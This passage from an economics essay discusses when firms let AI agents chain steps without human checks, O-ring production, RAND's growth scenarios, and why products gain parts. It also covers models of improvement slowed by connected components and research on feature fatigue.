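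With one check, all five steps succeed 77.4% of the time. The checker accepts these results and 30% of the bad ones, which make up another 6.8% of attempts. An average job takes 5.9 minutes of checking, and 8.1% of accepted jobs contain an error. With a check on every step, an average job takes 26.2 minutes, and 1.3% of accepted jobs contain an error. The extra 20.3 minutes lower the chance of an undetected error by 6.8 percentage points. Dividing 20.3 minutes by 6.8% gives a break-even point of about 300 minutes, so step-by-step checking is the better choice once an undetected error takes up more than about five hours of someone's time.

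A typing mistake in an internal memo costs much less than that, and a wrong payment to a supplier may cost much more. A firm could therefore sensibly buy a highly autonomous system for one job and refuse it for another, even if the AI was equally reliable at both. The break-even point is also sensitive to the quality of the final check. If that check missed only 5% of failures, like the other checks, an error would have to cost about 14,700 minutes before checking every step was worthwhile. With the original miss rates and an AI that succeeded at 99% of steps, the figure would be about 1,580 minutes. More reliable AI strengthens the case for leaving steps unchecked, as the argument from competition predicts, and so do final results that are easy to judge.

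### Sudden changes from small improvements

In the constructed example, with every mistake caught, the cheapest number of checks falls in jumps as the AI improves. It is cheapest for a person to check all five steps while the success rate is below 50%. The best number then drops to three, to two at about 62%, and to one at about 75%. The firm would therefore work the same way at 74% as at 63%, but would need one fewer check at 76%.

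The change can be larger when the steps differ. In the three-step example, suppose the AI's success rate at step A were below 95%. By the same arithmetic, at a rate just under 38%, the person would do A and B by hand, which takes 31 units. Just above 38%, it would take less human time to have the AI do both, with one check after B. This tiny increase in reliability barely changes the total human time, but it greatly increases the AI's autonomy because the person goes from doing two steps to checking one result.

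Demirer and colleagues also show that improvements in AI reduce human time unevenly. In one of their examples, an AI of general quality *a* succeeds at an easy step with probability *a* and at a hard one with probability *a*¹¹. Raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.92 reduces the human time from 14 units to about 10.3. Chaining the two steps then becomes worthwhile, and raising *a* from 0.92 to 1 reduces the time to 4. They suggest this could help explain why companies invest heavily in AI while the returns still look small.

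Such thresholds also make it harder to tell demand pull from supply push by looking at sales. If a slightly better model takes many firms past a threshold at once, sales of autonomous products will surge even though the firms still want to get the work done in the least time, as they did before. The firms' preferences determine where the threshold is, but when they cross it depends on the developer's progress.

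An economy might change more gradually than a single firm, because firms have different thresholds. Job boundaries may also shift slowly. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, models how firms group tasks into jobs and finds that when technology improves smoothly, the content of jobs usually changes smoothly too. In the model, jobs change abruptly when the number of jobs changes or when firms standardize the interfaces between tasks.

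### Evidence from recorded workflows

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues needed to know which steps AI could do, which steps people used it for, and the order of the steps. Their main source was O*NET, a US government database that divides more than 850 occupations into about 18,000 tasks. They measured AI's abilities with human ratings of whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. They measured use with the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches millions of conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks.

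O*NET does not record the order in which people do their tasks, so the researchers asked the language model GPT-5-mini to put each occupation's tasks in the most reasonable order. They also used a second dataset, from the business research organization American Productivity & Quality Center, which already lists steps in the order that practitioners gave. It describes processes such as procurement and order management, and has 13,482 steps in 525 groups. It has no information about AI, so the researchers gave each step the AI labels of the most similar O*NET task. Only 4% of the steps received a label showing AI use, compared with 13% in O*NET.

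They tested three predictions:

| Prediction | O*NET, with the order from GPT-5-mini | Business processes, with the order from practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| AI steps occur in runs | Average run of 1.45 steps, longer than in random reshufflings | Average run of 1.16 steps, also longer than in random reshufflings |
| People are more likely to use AI for a step if they use it for the step next to it | 4 to 6 percentage points more likely, after controls for occupation or type of activity | Too few comparable steps to test |
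| People use AI less where the suitable steps are scattered | No detectable effect | AI use lower by 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations for each standard deviation of scatter |

Without controls for differences between occupations or activities, the effect of neighboring steps was about 11 percentage points, so roughly half of it reflected those differences. With the controls, steps two places away made no detectable difference. This fits with the short runs, which average 1.45 steps and rarely extend that far.

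The test of the second prediction depends entirely on the order that GPT-5-mini produced. Demirer and colleagues tried ten other prompts and got similar results. Their method also largely reproduced the practitioners' order and the order in eight logs of real work, such as processing loan applications, so the order is unlikely to be arbitrary. But a language model, like a person, may tend to put similar tasks side by side, and similar tasks tend to suit AI equally well. AI use would then cluster even if nobody was trying to reduce checking. The business processes have a related weakness, because two similar steps may have matched the same O*NET task and received the same label.

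These data also don't directly measure autonomy. The researchers counted augmented and automated tasks together because the labels in the Anthropic data did not match the model's definitions. Two AI steps in a row could therefore be an unchecked chain, or two separate conversations in which someone read every answer. The results are good evidence that AI use depends on where a step comes in the workflow, but much weaker evidence that people skip checks to save time. Testing whether they do would require records of when users approved or interrupted the AI's work.

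### O-ring production and the value of the remaining human work

In the chaining model, a mistake costs another attempt. An older model deals with mistakes that nobody repairs. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named it after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although the shuttle had thousands of other components. Expected output is

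E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × q_n) × n × B

Here *k* is the amount of capital, α measures how much capital contributes, *n* is the number of tasks, and *B* is the output per worker with one unit of capital when every task is done perfectly. Each *q* is the average share of the product's value that survives one task. A worker with a *q* of 0.95 might ruin the product one time in twenty or always take 5% off its value. Because the qualities multiply, a firm cannot make up for one bad task with more work on another. Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

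Good work on one task is therefore worth more when the other tasks go well. Suppose the data scientist's project is worth $1,000 if all five steps are perfect, and the data scientist would present the findings at a quality of 0.95 and an AI at 0.80. If the AI does the other four steps at 0.80 each, about 41% of the value remains before the presentation, and having the data scientist present instead of the AI adds $61. If the AI improves to 0.99 on those four steps but not on the presentation, 96% remains and the data scientist adds $144, which more than doubles what the firm should pay to keep a person in the last step.

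Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, applied this to AI and added a limit on the worker's time. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better. If the data scientist has ten hours for five steps and the AI takes over three, the average time for each remaining step rises from two hours to five. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise while automation is partial, because the remaining tasks are bottlenecks for everything else. They also find that firms may have to automate several tasks at once or none, even if machines improve smoothly.

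In both models, a firm cannot decide whether to automate a step without considering the others, and automation may come in jumps. In the chaining model, the steps next to those the AI has taken over become more attractive to automate, because including them avoids another check. But in O-ring automation, a person now does those neighboring steps better than before, and a mistake in them wastes more good work, so the AI has to meet a higher standard to replace that person.

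Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether people can catch mistakes. If anyone can rerun a calculation in the data scientist's report, a failure wastes a few minutes and a long chain makes sense. But if the business question was badly chosen, the company may find out only after acting on the answer, and a person's judgment on that step becomes more valuable the better the later steps are done. This would favor long chains in the middle of a job and people at the points where mistakes are hard to detect, as in the data scientist's workflow in the original example.

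Kremer also considered work done in stages, where someone can discard a spoiled product before the next stage begins. The best workers then do the last stages, because a mistake there ruins something more valuable. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he added the face and hands. Checking between stages keeps a firm from spending good work on a product that is already spoiled. If an AI does the later stages at almost no cost, the firm has less reason to check early. But an early check can still save more than it costs if a later stage is a laboratory experiment or a print run.

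Kremer also used the O-ring model to argue that workers who make few mistakes will use more complex technologies, meaning ones with more tasks, since each additional task is another chance to ruin the product. If the same is true of AI, greater reliability would lead firms to attempt longer processes and check them less. Complexity and autonomy would then rise together because both depend on reliability, not because buyers of autonomy had asked for complexity. The chaining model does not include this effect, since Demirer and colleagues hold the number of steps fixed.

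### RAND's two worlds

A much larger estimate of what autonomy is worth comes from a report for the research organization RAND. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, compared two imaginary economies between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI makes human workers and researchers more productive but cannot replace them. In "Agent World", AI systems can do any job without supervision, and firms can get more of them by buying more computers. The difference appears in the equations for total output *Y*:

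Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1−α)

*K* is capital, α is capital's share of output, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of human workers, and *N* is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of ω people, and Sytsma varied ω from 1 to 10. In Agent World, AI also adds to the research workforce, which speeds up the growth of *A*.

Across 1,000 simulations with different assumptions, the economy grew by an average of 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, compared with 1.8% without AI. By 2045, Agent World's output was on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's. A few extreme simulations raise that average considerably. The median growth rate in Agent World was 4.6%, and compounding each world's median rate for twenty years makes Agent World's economy only about 1.7 times as large as Tool World's.

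Sytsma acknowledges that the direction of the result is unsurprising, because the size of the human population limits growth in Tool World by definition. Tool World still came out slightly ahead in about 2% of the simulations, when agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce. The model assumes that developers have made agents safe and that society adapts without disruption. It also assumes that agents need no human checks, so the checking cost that is central to the chaining model is zero.

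The two worlds differ in ability as well as autonomy. Tool World has narrow systems, while Agent World has systems that match or exceed people at everything. A fairer test of autonomy would give both worlds the same AI and require human approval in only one. Feng and colleagues took this approach when they described one agent at five levels of autonomy. The model cannot show how much of the difference between the worlds would remain, but some probably would, because a limited number of people can approve only so much work. Amdahl's law describes the same kind of limit.

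Economy-wide growth is also a poor guide to demand. Much of Agent World's advantage comes from new ideas that raise everyone's productivity, and a firm that buys an agent receives only a small part of that benefit. In the simulations, most of the gain from AI researchers appeared only once they made up more than 90% of the research workforce, while shares of 10% to 50% brought small improvements. A government might see this as a reason to encourage agents, but an individual buyer in the early years would see little of the gain and would not pay for the rest.

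### Trading quality for effort

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues call individual users' demand for agents a derived demand, because people want the result and get no pleasure from watching an agent compile a list of gas grill prices. They say people use agents either because an agent may make a better decision than they would, or because it may make a similar or even worse one with much less effort.

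A decision can therefore be worth delegating even when the agent is bad at it. If two hours of searching would find a grill $20 cheaper than the one an agent picks, anyone who values their time at more than $10 an hour is better off letting the agent choose. The chaining model doesn't allow for accepting a somewhat worse result, because the firm in it repeats every failed attempt until the result is right. Buyers who will accept one have less reason to check the agent's work and would want more autonomy than the model predicts.

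Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to become popular first in markets where people already hire someone to act for them, such as real estate and job search. The stakes and effort in these markets are high, so an agent could save a lot of work but could also make serious mistakes. How well an agent does will depend partly on how hard it is to explain what the user wants. A home seller mostly cares about the price and speed of the sale, while a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout and dozens of other things, and small errors in describing these preferences can add up.

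*An Economy of AI Agents* describes a model by the economist Annie Liang in which an AI copy of a person searches for a match among an unlimited number of other people's copies. The search takes almost no effort, but each copy represents its owner slightly inaccurately. When enough different qualities matter, the person would do better by meeting just two candidates face to face. The effort saved by using the agent then can't make up for its errors, unless the person values that saving more than the quality of the match.

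Agents may also need to recognize when to stop and ask. Shahidi and colleagues treat this as a central design problem, because an agent that never defers to its user may overreach, while one that always defers saves no effort. They think the reasons for wanting agents are clear, but write that how those reasons will translate into "a willingness to pay is less clear".

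## Why technologies gain parts, and why connected parts slow them down

The chaining model takes the number of steps in a job as given, so it cannot explain why a product gains parts over the years. The economist W. Brian Arthur attributed this growth to competition. Sellers under pressure to improve a product run into its limits, and they often get past them by adding parts. In a later model by McNerney and colleagues, these additions can slow further improvement, depending on how many other parts each one affects.

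### Arthur's three mechanisms

In *On the Evolution of Complexity* (1993), Arthur proposed three ways complexity tends to grow. One is diversity, where new kinds of product create openings for others. Athenarium's *Formation and the economy*, a summary of Arthur's later work, gives the example of the microprocessor, which opened markets for motherboards, hard drives, software packages and laser printers. This made the computer industry more complex, although each product in it could still be simple.

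Another mechanism, which Arthur later called structural deepening, takes place inside a single product. Engineers add subsystems to overcome a performance limit, make the product work in a wider range of conditions, or handle exceptional circumstances. He called the third mechanism "capturing software", in which a system takes over simpler elements and "programs" them by combining them in different ways for different purposes. For instance, once people understood the rules of electromagnetism, they could combine a few kinds of component into circuits for almost anything. A scaffold that calls the same language model to read a contract, calculate an amount and write a letter resembles this mechanism too, though Arthur was writing long before such software existed.

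Structural deepening is the mechanism most directly relevant to design complexity. Arthur's main example, in *Why Do Things Become More Complex?* (1993), is the jet engine. Frank Whittle's original design from the early 1930s had one moving part, a compressor joined to a turbine. Then "commercial and military interests" kept pressing for engines that were more powerful and worked in more extreme conditions.

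Arthur's slides for a 2008 workshop, *Technologies and Improvement*, trace some of the additions. To raise the air pressure, engineers used a series of compressors. These had to work at different speeds and altitudes, so engineers added guide vanes to regulate the incoming air. The vanes needed a control assembly to sense the conditions and adjust the vanes' position. The compressed air could now surge backwards through the engine, so engineers added valves to release it, and the valves needed their own sensors and controls. According to Arthur, Whittle's 1936 prototype had a few hundred parts, while a modern engine has more than 22,000 and is 40 to 50 times as powerful. If "a few hundred" means 300 to 500, the number of parts grew by a factor of 44 to 73, at least roughly as much as the power.

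Complexity can also fall sharply. Arthur thought growth through diversity and growth through added subsystems were both reversible. He described a cycle in which engineers add subsystems until the returns diminish, and then someone finds a simpler principle. Whittle's engine was one such simplification, replacing piston engines that had become extremely complicated by the 1930s. Arthur thought complexity usually increases a little over the long run, but a product that has gained parts for several years may still be about to lose most of them.

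Arthur also doubted that all of the growth is useful. Stanford University had 12 administrators in 1896, and by 1993 it had more than the British had used to run India in the 1830s. This was partly because managing research grants had become more complicated. But he thought new offices often survive because people's careers depend on them and outside competition is too weak to remove them. A product could similarly keep features that no customer would pay for, so a rising number of parts is not in itself evidence of demand.

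The jet engine is also an example Arthur chose because it illustrates the point. Vaesen and Houkes (2017), in *Complexity and technological evolution*, looked for evidence that human technology becomes more complex in general. They found few usable datasets. These were not a representative sample, measured different things and did not always show an increase. They concluded that the evidence neither supports nor undermines a general trend. Their subject was human culture as a whole, including stone tools and spears, so a trend might still exist among modern products that face strong competition. Selected examples such as jet engines, smartphones and space shuttles are not enough to establish one.

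### From a larger market to more parts

Arthur took the pressure from buyers for granted. Economists have measured one form of that pressure, the effect of a larger market on invention. In *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), Jacob Schmookler compared patents with purchases of capital goods such as railway equipment. Patenting tended to rise and fall after purchases did, and industries that bought more equipment attracted more inventions. Schmookler inferred that inventors work on the kinds of goods buyers are spending money on, although critics of this demand-pull view have questioned how much such comparisons prove.

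A good invention can enlarge its own market, which makes it hard to tell whether larger markets lead to more invention. Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn avoided this problem in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004) by using changes in the age of the American population. When a large generation reaches middle age, the market for drugs that middle-aged people take grows, regardless of what drug companies have invented. They found that a 1% increase in the potential market for a category of drugs led to roughly 4% to 6% more new drugs in that category.

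These studies count inventions, which can be simple. Schmookler's examples included the horseshoe, which attracted patents for as long as people depended on horses but stayed very simple. A new drug usually has a single active ingredient. A larger market seems to bring more products, which fits Arthur's mechanism of diversity, but these results don't show that each product gains parts.

The economist John Sutton came closer to this question in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), because he studied how much firms spend on improving their products. Developing an improvement often costs the same however many customers a firm has. Suppose a software company can spend $2 million on a change that makes its accounting package worth $10 more to each customer. With 100,000 customers, the change brings in at most $1 million, so the company would lose money. With a million customers, it could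 bring in $10 million. Once one company has made the change, its rivals have to match it or lose customers. Sutton therefore argued that when buyers respond to quality, market growth raises the amount each leading firm spends instead of making room for ever more small firms.

Sutton tested this on 20 food and drink industries in six countries, where much of the spending went on advertising. "Quality" in his theory is whatever makes buyers willing to pay more, so advertising can raise the quality of a soup without changing its ingredients. The accounting company could spend its $2 million on advertising, faster code for its existing functions, a license for a better AI model, or a new component. Only the new component clearly adds to the design's complexity.

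The argument from demand to complexity therefore works only if adding parts is often the cheapest or only way to raise quality. Arthur asserted something like this when he wrote that engineers sometimes improve a jet engine with better materials, but "more often by adding a subsystem". He gave several examples of each method, including better materials in the combustion chamber and a cooling system that kept the turbine blades from melting. But he did not count how often engineers used either method, and the balance could easily differ in other industries. If a company can replace its AI model with a better one, as an engine maker might substitute a stronger alloy, it may be able to satisfy more demanding customers without adding parts.

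Autonomy might be hard to provide without extra parts. Vaesen and Houkes point out that an automatic gearbox has more components than a manual one, and probably denser connections, yet is simpler to use because the driver no longer has to change gear. Similarly, software that sends invoices without an employee's approval needs some way to check for problems the employee might have noticed, such as a customer having closed its account or disputing the last bill. Arthur expected engineers to add subsystems to handle exceptional circumstances like these.

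There are ways around this, however. The software could ask for help in unusual cases, which would lower its autonomy only slightly if such cases were rare. A general-purpose AI model might handle many of them without a separate component for each. Removing the employee also makes some software unnecessary, as with Intuit's payment reminders. The gearbox shows that a product can gain parts because its buyers want to do less, but not that this is the usual result.

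### A model of improvement by trial and error

A company that adds a subsystem also has to take it into account the next time it wants to improve the product. McNerney and colleagues built a model of this problem for the cost of making something. In the model, a production process has *n* parts, and the total cost is the sum of the costs of the parts. A part can also be a step, such as moving a box across a room, which a firm might do first with a forklift and later with a conveyor belt. In the simplest version, a change to any part affects the costs of *d* parts, including the part itself. Each attempt at improvement has four steps:

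1. Pick a part at random.
2. Find every part whose cost depends on it.
3. Draw a new cost at random for each of those parts.
4. If the new costs add up to less than the old ones, keep all the changes. Otherwise, discard them all.

For instance, if an invoicing program's tax table affects four other parts, a cheaper way to store tax rates is worth adopting only when it saves more than it adds to the cost of those parts.

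To see why progress slows, suppose first that there is only one part, and that its new cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the current cost is *c*, the chance that a new draw is lower is also *c*. When it is lower, it cuts the cost in half on average. The average change per attempt is therefore about

dc/dt ≈ −c × (c/2) = −c²/2

and after many attempts, the cost falls roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of attempts. The cheaper the part becomes, the fewer of the possible changes would make it cheaper still.

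Connections make an improvement much less likely. When a change affects *d* parts, their new costs have to beat the old total together. If the total is *C*, and *C* is no more than 1, the chance of this is

C^d / d!

where *d*! means *d* × (*d* − 1) × … × 1. Suppose that every part has already come down to a cost of 0.1. A change that affects only one part then has a 1 in 10 chance of being an improvement. If it affects three parts, the chance is 1 in 222, and if it affects six, about 1 in 15,000.

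McNerney and colleagues also allow some parts of a technology to be inherently harder to improve than a uniform draw would suggest. They assume that, for low costs, the chance of drawing a cost below *c* is proportional to *c*^γ, so a higher γ makes cheap alternatives rarer. Their result is that the cost after *t* attempts is approximately

c(t) = c(0) × (1 + t/t₀)^(−1/(γd))

Here *t*₀ is a constant that determines how long the early, slower phase lasts. After this phase, cost follows a power law, which means that each doubling of the number of attempts cuts it by the same percentage. The exponent is 1/(γ*d**), where *d** is the design complexity. If every part affects the same number of parts, *d** is simply *d*. With γ = 1, the formula gives these figures once the early phase is over:

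| Design complexity *d** | Fall in cost when attempts double | Cost after 1,000 times as many attempts | Increase in attempts needed to cut the cost to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% of the start | 10 times |
| 2 | 29% | 3.2% of the start | 100 times |
| 3 | 21% | 10% of the start | 1,000 times |
| 6 | 11% | 32% of the start | 1,000,000 times |

Engineers would need a thousand times as many attempts to cut the cost to a tenth when the design complexity is 3, and a million times as many when it is 6.

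The figures for a complexity of 3 are close to what historians of technology have often found. In many industries, cost falls by about 20% each time cumulative production doubles. This match is encouraging but falls well short of confirming the model, because a complexity of 6 with γ = 0.5 would give the same curve, and nobody has a good independent way to measure γ. Cumulative production is also only a stand-in for the number of attempts at improvement.

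### Bottlenecks and modules

In real products, some parts affect many others and some affect none. A part can become cheaper when someone works on it directly, or when someone works on another part that affects it, and the easiest of these routes determines how fast it improves in the long run. The technology as a whole then improves at the rate of its slowest part, because that part eventually makes up most of the remaining cost. McNerney and colleagues express this as

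d* = max over i of ( min over j of d_j )

where *i* is any part, *j* is any part that affects *i* (including *i* itself), and *d_j* is the number of parts that *j* affects.

Suppose the invoicing program has five parts. The tax table affects all five, the invoice affects itself and the reminder, and the ledger, the reminder and the payment link each affect only themselves. On average, each part affects two parts. But only a change to the tax table can improve it, and every such change affects all five parts, so the design complexity is 5. With γ = 1, doubling the number of attempts would cut the cost by only 13%. Programmers could soon make the ledger cheaper, but the tax table would slow the fall in the program's total cost.

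Bottlenecks also affect how steady progress is. McNerney and colleagues simulated three seven-part designs 50,000 times each. In a design with four equally slow parts, the cost fell fairly steadily, because gains in one part helped make up for delays in the others. In a design with a single worst part, the cost barely changed for long periods, then dropped sharply when an attempt to improve that part finally succeeded. A product can therefore improve suddenly without any increase in demand or in its makers' effort.

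The exponent depends on how the parts are connected, not on how many there are. A product with thousands of parts can improve as fast in percentage terms as one with ten, if its parts are as loosely connected. The number of parts does affect the length of the early phase, because *t*₀ is proportional to *n*. With the same starting cost and connections, a product with twice as many parts needs twice as many attempts to reach any given cost. This disadvantage is small compared with the thousandfold difference between complexities of 3 and 6.

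Engineers can take advantage of this by dividing a product into modules, groups of parts that are closely connected to one another but only loosely to the rest. Herbert Simon explained the benefit in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) with a story about two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One builds stable groups of ten parts, then joins the groups. The other assembles the whole watch in one go, and it falls apart whenever a customer interrupts the work. If the chance of an interruption is 1% at each part, the second watchmaker has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of finishing a watch before the next interruption, and needs thousands of times as long as the first to make one. Long chains of unchecked AI steps often fail for the same reason, because the chances of success at each step multiply.

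Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark applied the idea to computers in *Design Rules* (2000). Their main case is the System/360, a range of computers that IBM introduced in the 1960s. IBM's designers decided in advance how the processors, disk drives and printers would connect, then let teams design the inside of each module freely. Teams could change a disk drive without consulting the people who made the processor, and other companies began to sell drives that worked with IBM's machines. Many groups could therefore try improvements at the same time, and customers could combine the best results.

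The invoicing program could use the same method. If its designers fix the format in which the tax table supplies rates, a programmer can reorganize the table without changing anything else. The design complexity then falls from 5 to 2, and the saving from a doubling of attempts rises from 13% to 29%. But if a new law introduces a tax that the format cannot express, someone will still have to change every part that reads the table.

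Many of the parts added to Arthur's jet engine were hard to separate in this way. A valve that prevents surges exists because of what the compressors do, and it needs sensors that react to them. Such a subsystem can still be worth adding, because the model describes how fast a product gets cheaper, not how good it is now. An airline may prefer a powerful engine that improves slowly to a weak one that improves fast. A company that has to win customers this year might likewise accept extra connections, even if they make next year's improvements harder.

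### Evidence from patents

In *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, Basnet and Magee (2017) report what they call the first empirical test of whether connected parts slow improvement. They used an extended version of the model, which predicts that a technology's annual rate of improvement is proportional to 1/*d*. They compared this prediction with performance data for 27 technologies, including batteries, wind power and CT scanners, which improved by 3% to 65% a year.

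They could not count the connections directly, because that usually requires interviewing many of the engineers who worked on a product. Instead, they searched patents for six words that often indicate one part is interfering with another. One was "prevent", as in a patent explaining that a capacitor needs a tight seal to prevent its liquid from leaking and damaging nearby components. Technologies whose patents had fewer of these words improved faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, so differences in the count could account for about 31% of the variation in the rates.

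This evidence moderately supports the model. A patent can mention a problem unrelated to connections between parts, such as slow scanning in one CT patent. A field where progress has been difficult for decades may also produce more patents about its difficulties, in which case slow progress would explain the wording rather than the reverse.

Basnet and Magee also draw on work by the engineer Daniel Whitney to discuss why some technologies have more connections than others. Machines such as engines process large amounts of power, which causes side effects such as heat that designers must manage elsewhere in the machine. These machines also have to be light and compact, so one part often does several jobs. Computer chips process information at very low power, and their designers can keep one component from disturbing the next. If Whitney is right, connected parts should be less of a problem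 for software, which has no weight and gives off no heat of its own.

### How far the model applies to software and AI

Programs are harder to divide into modules than this suggests. In *The Evolutionary Ecology of Software* (2025), Valverde, Vidiella and Duran-Nebreda describe programs as networks in which each file links to the files it uses. Most files have few links, but a few hubs are each used by a very large number of other files. The number of files with *k* incoming links falls roughly as 1/*k*², so files with ten times as many incoming links are about a hundred times rarer, but a large program still has some. In McNerney and colleagues' terms, a hub can affect a great many other parts and may therefore become a bottleneck.

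Programmers did not plan this pattern. Valverde and colleagues reproduce it with a simple model in which each new file links to some existing files and copies some of their links, much as programmers build new code from old. Depending on the amount of copying, the average number of links per file either levels off or grows steeply. Real programs seem to be on the boundary between the two, where the average grows with the logarithm of the number of files. A program that grew from a thousand files to a million would therefore have about twice as many links per file. If its design complexity also doubled, from 3 to 6, further improvement would slow down as in the table above. This complexity would come from the way programmers work, even if buyers wanted none of it.

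However, counting links probably overstates the problem. A programmer can often rewrite the inside of a hub without affecting the files that use it, as long as it still accepts the same inputs and returns the same results. A link causes trouble only when a change on one side forces a change on the other, which is what the model's *d* is supposed to measure.

For AI systems, it matters a great deal whether the parts belong to the scaffold or to the trained model. A language model's parameters are densely connected, and changing a few can alter its answers on many subjects. If developers had to improve the model by making random changes and keeping the ones that helped, the formula implies that they would make almost no progress. Training instead calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's errors, then adjusts all the parameters together to reduce those errors.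 The trial-and-error model therefore explains little about the complexity inside a trained model.

The model fits a scaffold better, since people revise scaffolds piece by piece and keep the changes that work. Suppose five AI agents prepare an invoice together. If each agent reads everything the others write, a change to one agent's instructions can affect all five, and the design complexity is 5. If each agent passes its result only to the next, a change directly affects at most two, and the design complexity is 2. With γ = 1, doubling the number of attempts would cut the cost by 13% in the first arrangement and 29% in the second. The 29% figure is optimistic if a mistake by the first agent can pass unnoticed to the last.

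The model also assumes that costs add up across parts. This assumption fits token costs well, since the total is the sum of what each agent uses, but it fits reliability poorly, because the chance that five agents all succeed is the product of their separate chances. McNerney and colleagues say their results hold for any performance measure that adds up across the parts, which would exclude reliability. Their model doesn't cover the cost of maintaining AI software after release, which can be large.

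McNerney and colleagues point out two further simplifications in the model. Engineers know some science and remember what failed before, so they should do better than the model's random search predicts. The model also keeps the connections between parts fixed, whereas engineers often improve a product by redesigning them. This is easier in software than in an engine, and a team that finds its five agents interfering with one another can rearrange them in an afternoon.

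AI could also make attempts much faster, because a coding agent can write and test many versions of a component in the time a programmer takes to write one. With a design complexity of 3, a thousand times as many attempts would cut the cost to a tenth. With a complexity of 6, the same number of attempts would cut it to about a third. Each attempt also requires comparing the old and new results across every part that the change affects, and if a person has to do that, faster coding will not be enough.

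## The argument that buyers and builders avoid complexity

An extra component creates work even if it never fails. Customers may have to learn how to use it, and programmers have to keep it working whenever something around it changes. According to this argument, the extra work often outweighs the component's benefits, so buyers stop paying for further improvement and experienced builders keep their designs small.

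### Products that outrun their buyers

The business scholar Clayton Christensen argued in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) that companies often improve a product faster than most customers can use the improvements. They have good reason to, because the most demanding customers tend to be the most profitable. In a later book with Michael Raynor, he wrote that the pace of improvement "almost always outstrips the ability of customers in any given tier" to use it, a passage quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* Their example is the early personal computer. Typists had to pause while the processor caught up, so a faster one was worth paying for. Once processors could keep up, people who only typed letters gained little from more speed.

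*Identifying Overshot Customers*, a chapter from a guide to Christensen's ideas, calls this overshooting. Overshooting lets other companies compete on something the leading firms have neglected, such as convenience. One of Christensen's own examples is QuickBooks. Other accounting packages of the early 1990s suited trained accountants, while Intuit sold small firms a simpler one that didn't require them to understand double-entry bookkeeping. By his account, QuickBooks took about 70% of the market within two years.

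Christensen also described a typical order in which buyers' priorities change, which SuperSummary's study guide to the book lists as functionality, reliability, convenience and price. When products satisfy buyers on one of these, competition moves to the next. Autonomy is largely a form of convenience, so this theory could support both sides of the argument about AI. A firm that already finds its AI-written invoices accurate might refuse to pay for a larger model but pay extra to avoid having to approve each invoice.

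The theory has a mixed record. For their *MIT Sloan Management Review* article, Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked 79 experts about 77 of the cases in Christensen's books. Only seven cases fitted all four elements of the theory, one of which is overshooting. Overshooting therefore seems to happen in some markets, and showing that it happens in AI requires separate evidence.

### More features before use, fewer after

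Customers can also choose a product that is too complicated for them. *Feature Fatigue* (Thompson, Hamilton and Rust, 2005) showed this in three studies with simulated video and music players. The participants were college students, according to Entrepreneur's *Create a Product Your Customers Will Want*, so the results may not apply directly to firms buying software.

In the first study, 130 people chose among three models, the simplest with seven features and the fullest with 21. About 62% chose the fullest. AcaWiki's *Feature Fatigue*, a summary of the paper, explains that participants expected models with more features to be harder to use but still preferred them. In the second study, people assembled their own product from a list of 25 features and picked about 20 on average.

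The third study compared people's preferences before and after they had used a player. *Feature Fatigue Research Proves Simpler Products Are Better* (2006), from the Robert H. Smith School of Business, reports that 66% preferred the model with the most features before use, but 56% preferred a simpler one afterward. The share favoring the model with the most features therefore fell to 44%. It could still have been the most popular of the three, since the other 56% were split between two simpler models.

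In these results, buyers choosing a product judge it mostly by what it can do, which favors complexity. After some use, they give more weight to how easy it is to operate, and some regret their choice. Thompson and colleagues also built a mathematical model of the seller's side, in which winning the most first purchases takes more features than earning the most from customers over time.

A hypothetical subscription business shows why a seller might still add the features. Suppose 40 of every 100 shoppers would buy a simple invoicing product, and 90% of its customers would renew each year. An elaborate version would attract 60 of every 100 shoppers, but only 80% of its customers would renew each year.

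| | Simple version | Elaborate version |
|---|---|---|
| Customers in year 1 | 40 | 60 |
| Customers in year 5 | 26 | 25 |
| Total years of subscription sold by the end of year 10 | 261 | 268 |
| Total in the long run | 400 | 300 |

The simple version eventually earns a third more at the same price. But it doesn't have more customers until the fifth year, and its total sales don't catch up until the eleventh. A start-up that has to show investors rapid growth next year would build the elaborate version, even if its managers knew all of this.

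Some companies have removed features they had added. Mercedes-Benz removed more than 600 electronic functions from its cars, according to *Defeating Feature Fatigue*, CBS News' summary of a business article on the research. Some of the functions annoyed drivers, such as one that stored the driver's seat position in the car key, so that anyone who borrowed a spouse's key got the spouse's seat position. The electronics had also caused important parts to malfunction and made testing more expensive, so the company had reasons to simplify even where drivers didn't mind.

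The experiments measured features that the user has to operate, not a product's internal parts. An AI agent might have a complicated scaffold and still present the user with a single text box. It might even eliminate feature fatigue by operating the features itself. For AI, the closest equivalent to that fatigue is probably the effort of checking the agent's work. A manager at a demonstration sees the agent finish a month's invoices in a few minutes, and a clerk later finds out how long they take to check. Because the buyer and the user in a company are often different people, the gap between demand before and after use could be wider than it was among the students. Free trials and billing by the token narrow the gap, since a disappointed customer can leave within days.

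### Price against capability in AI models

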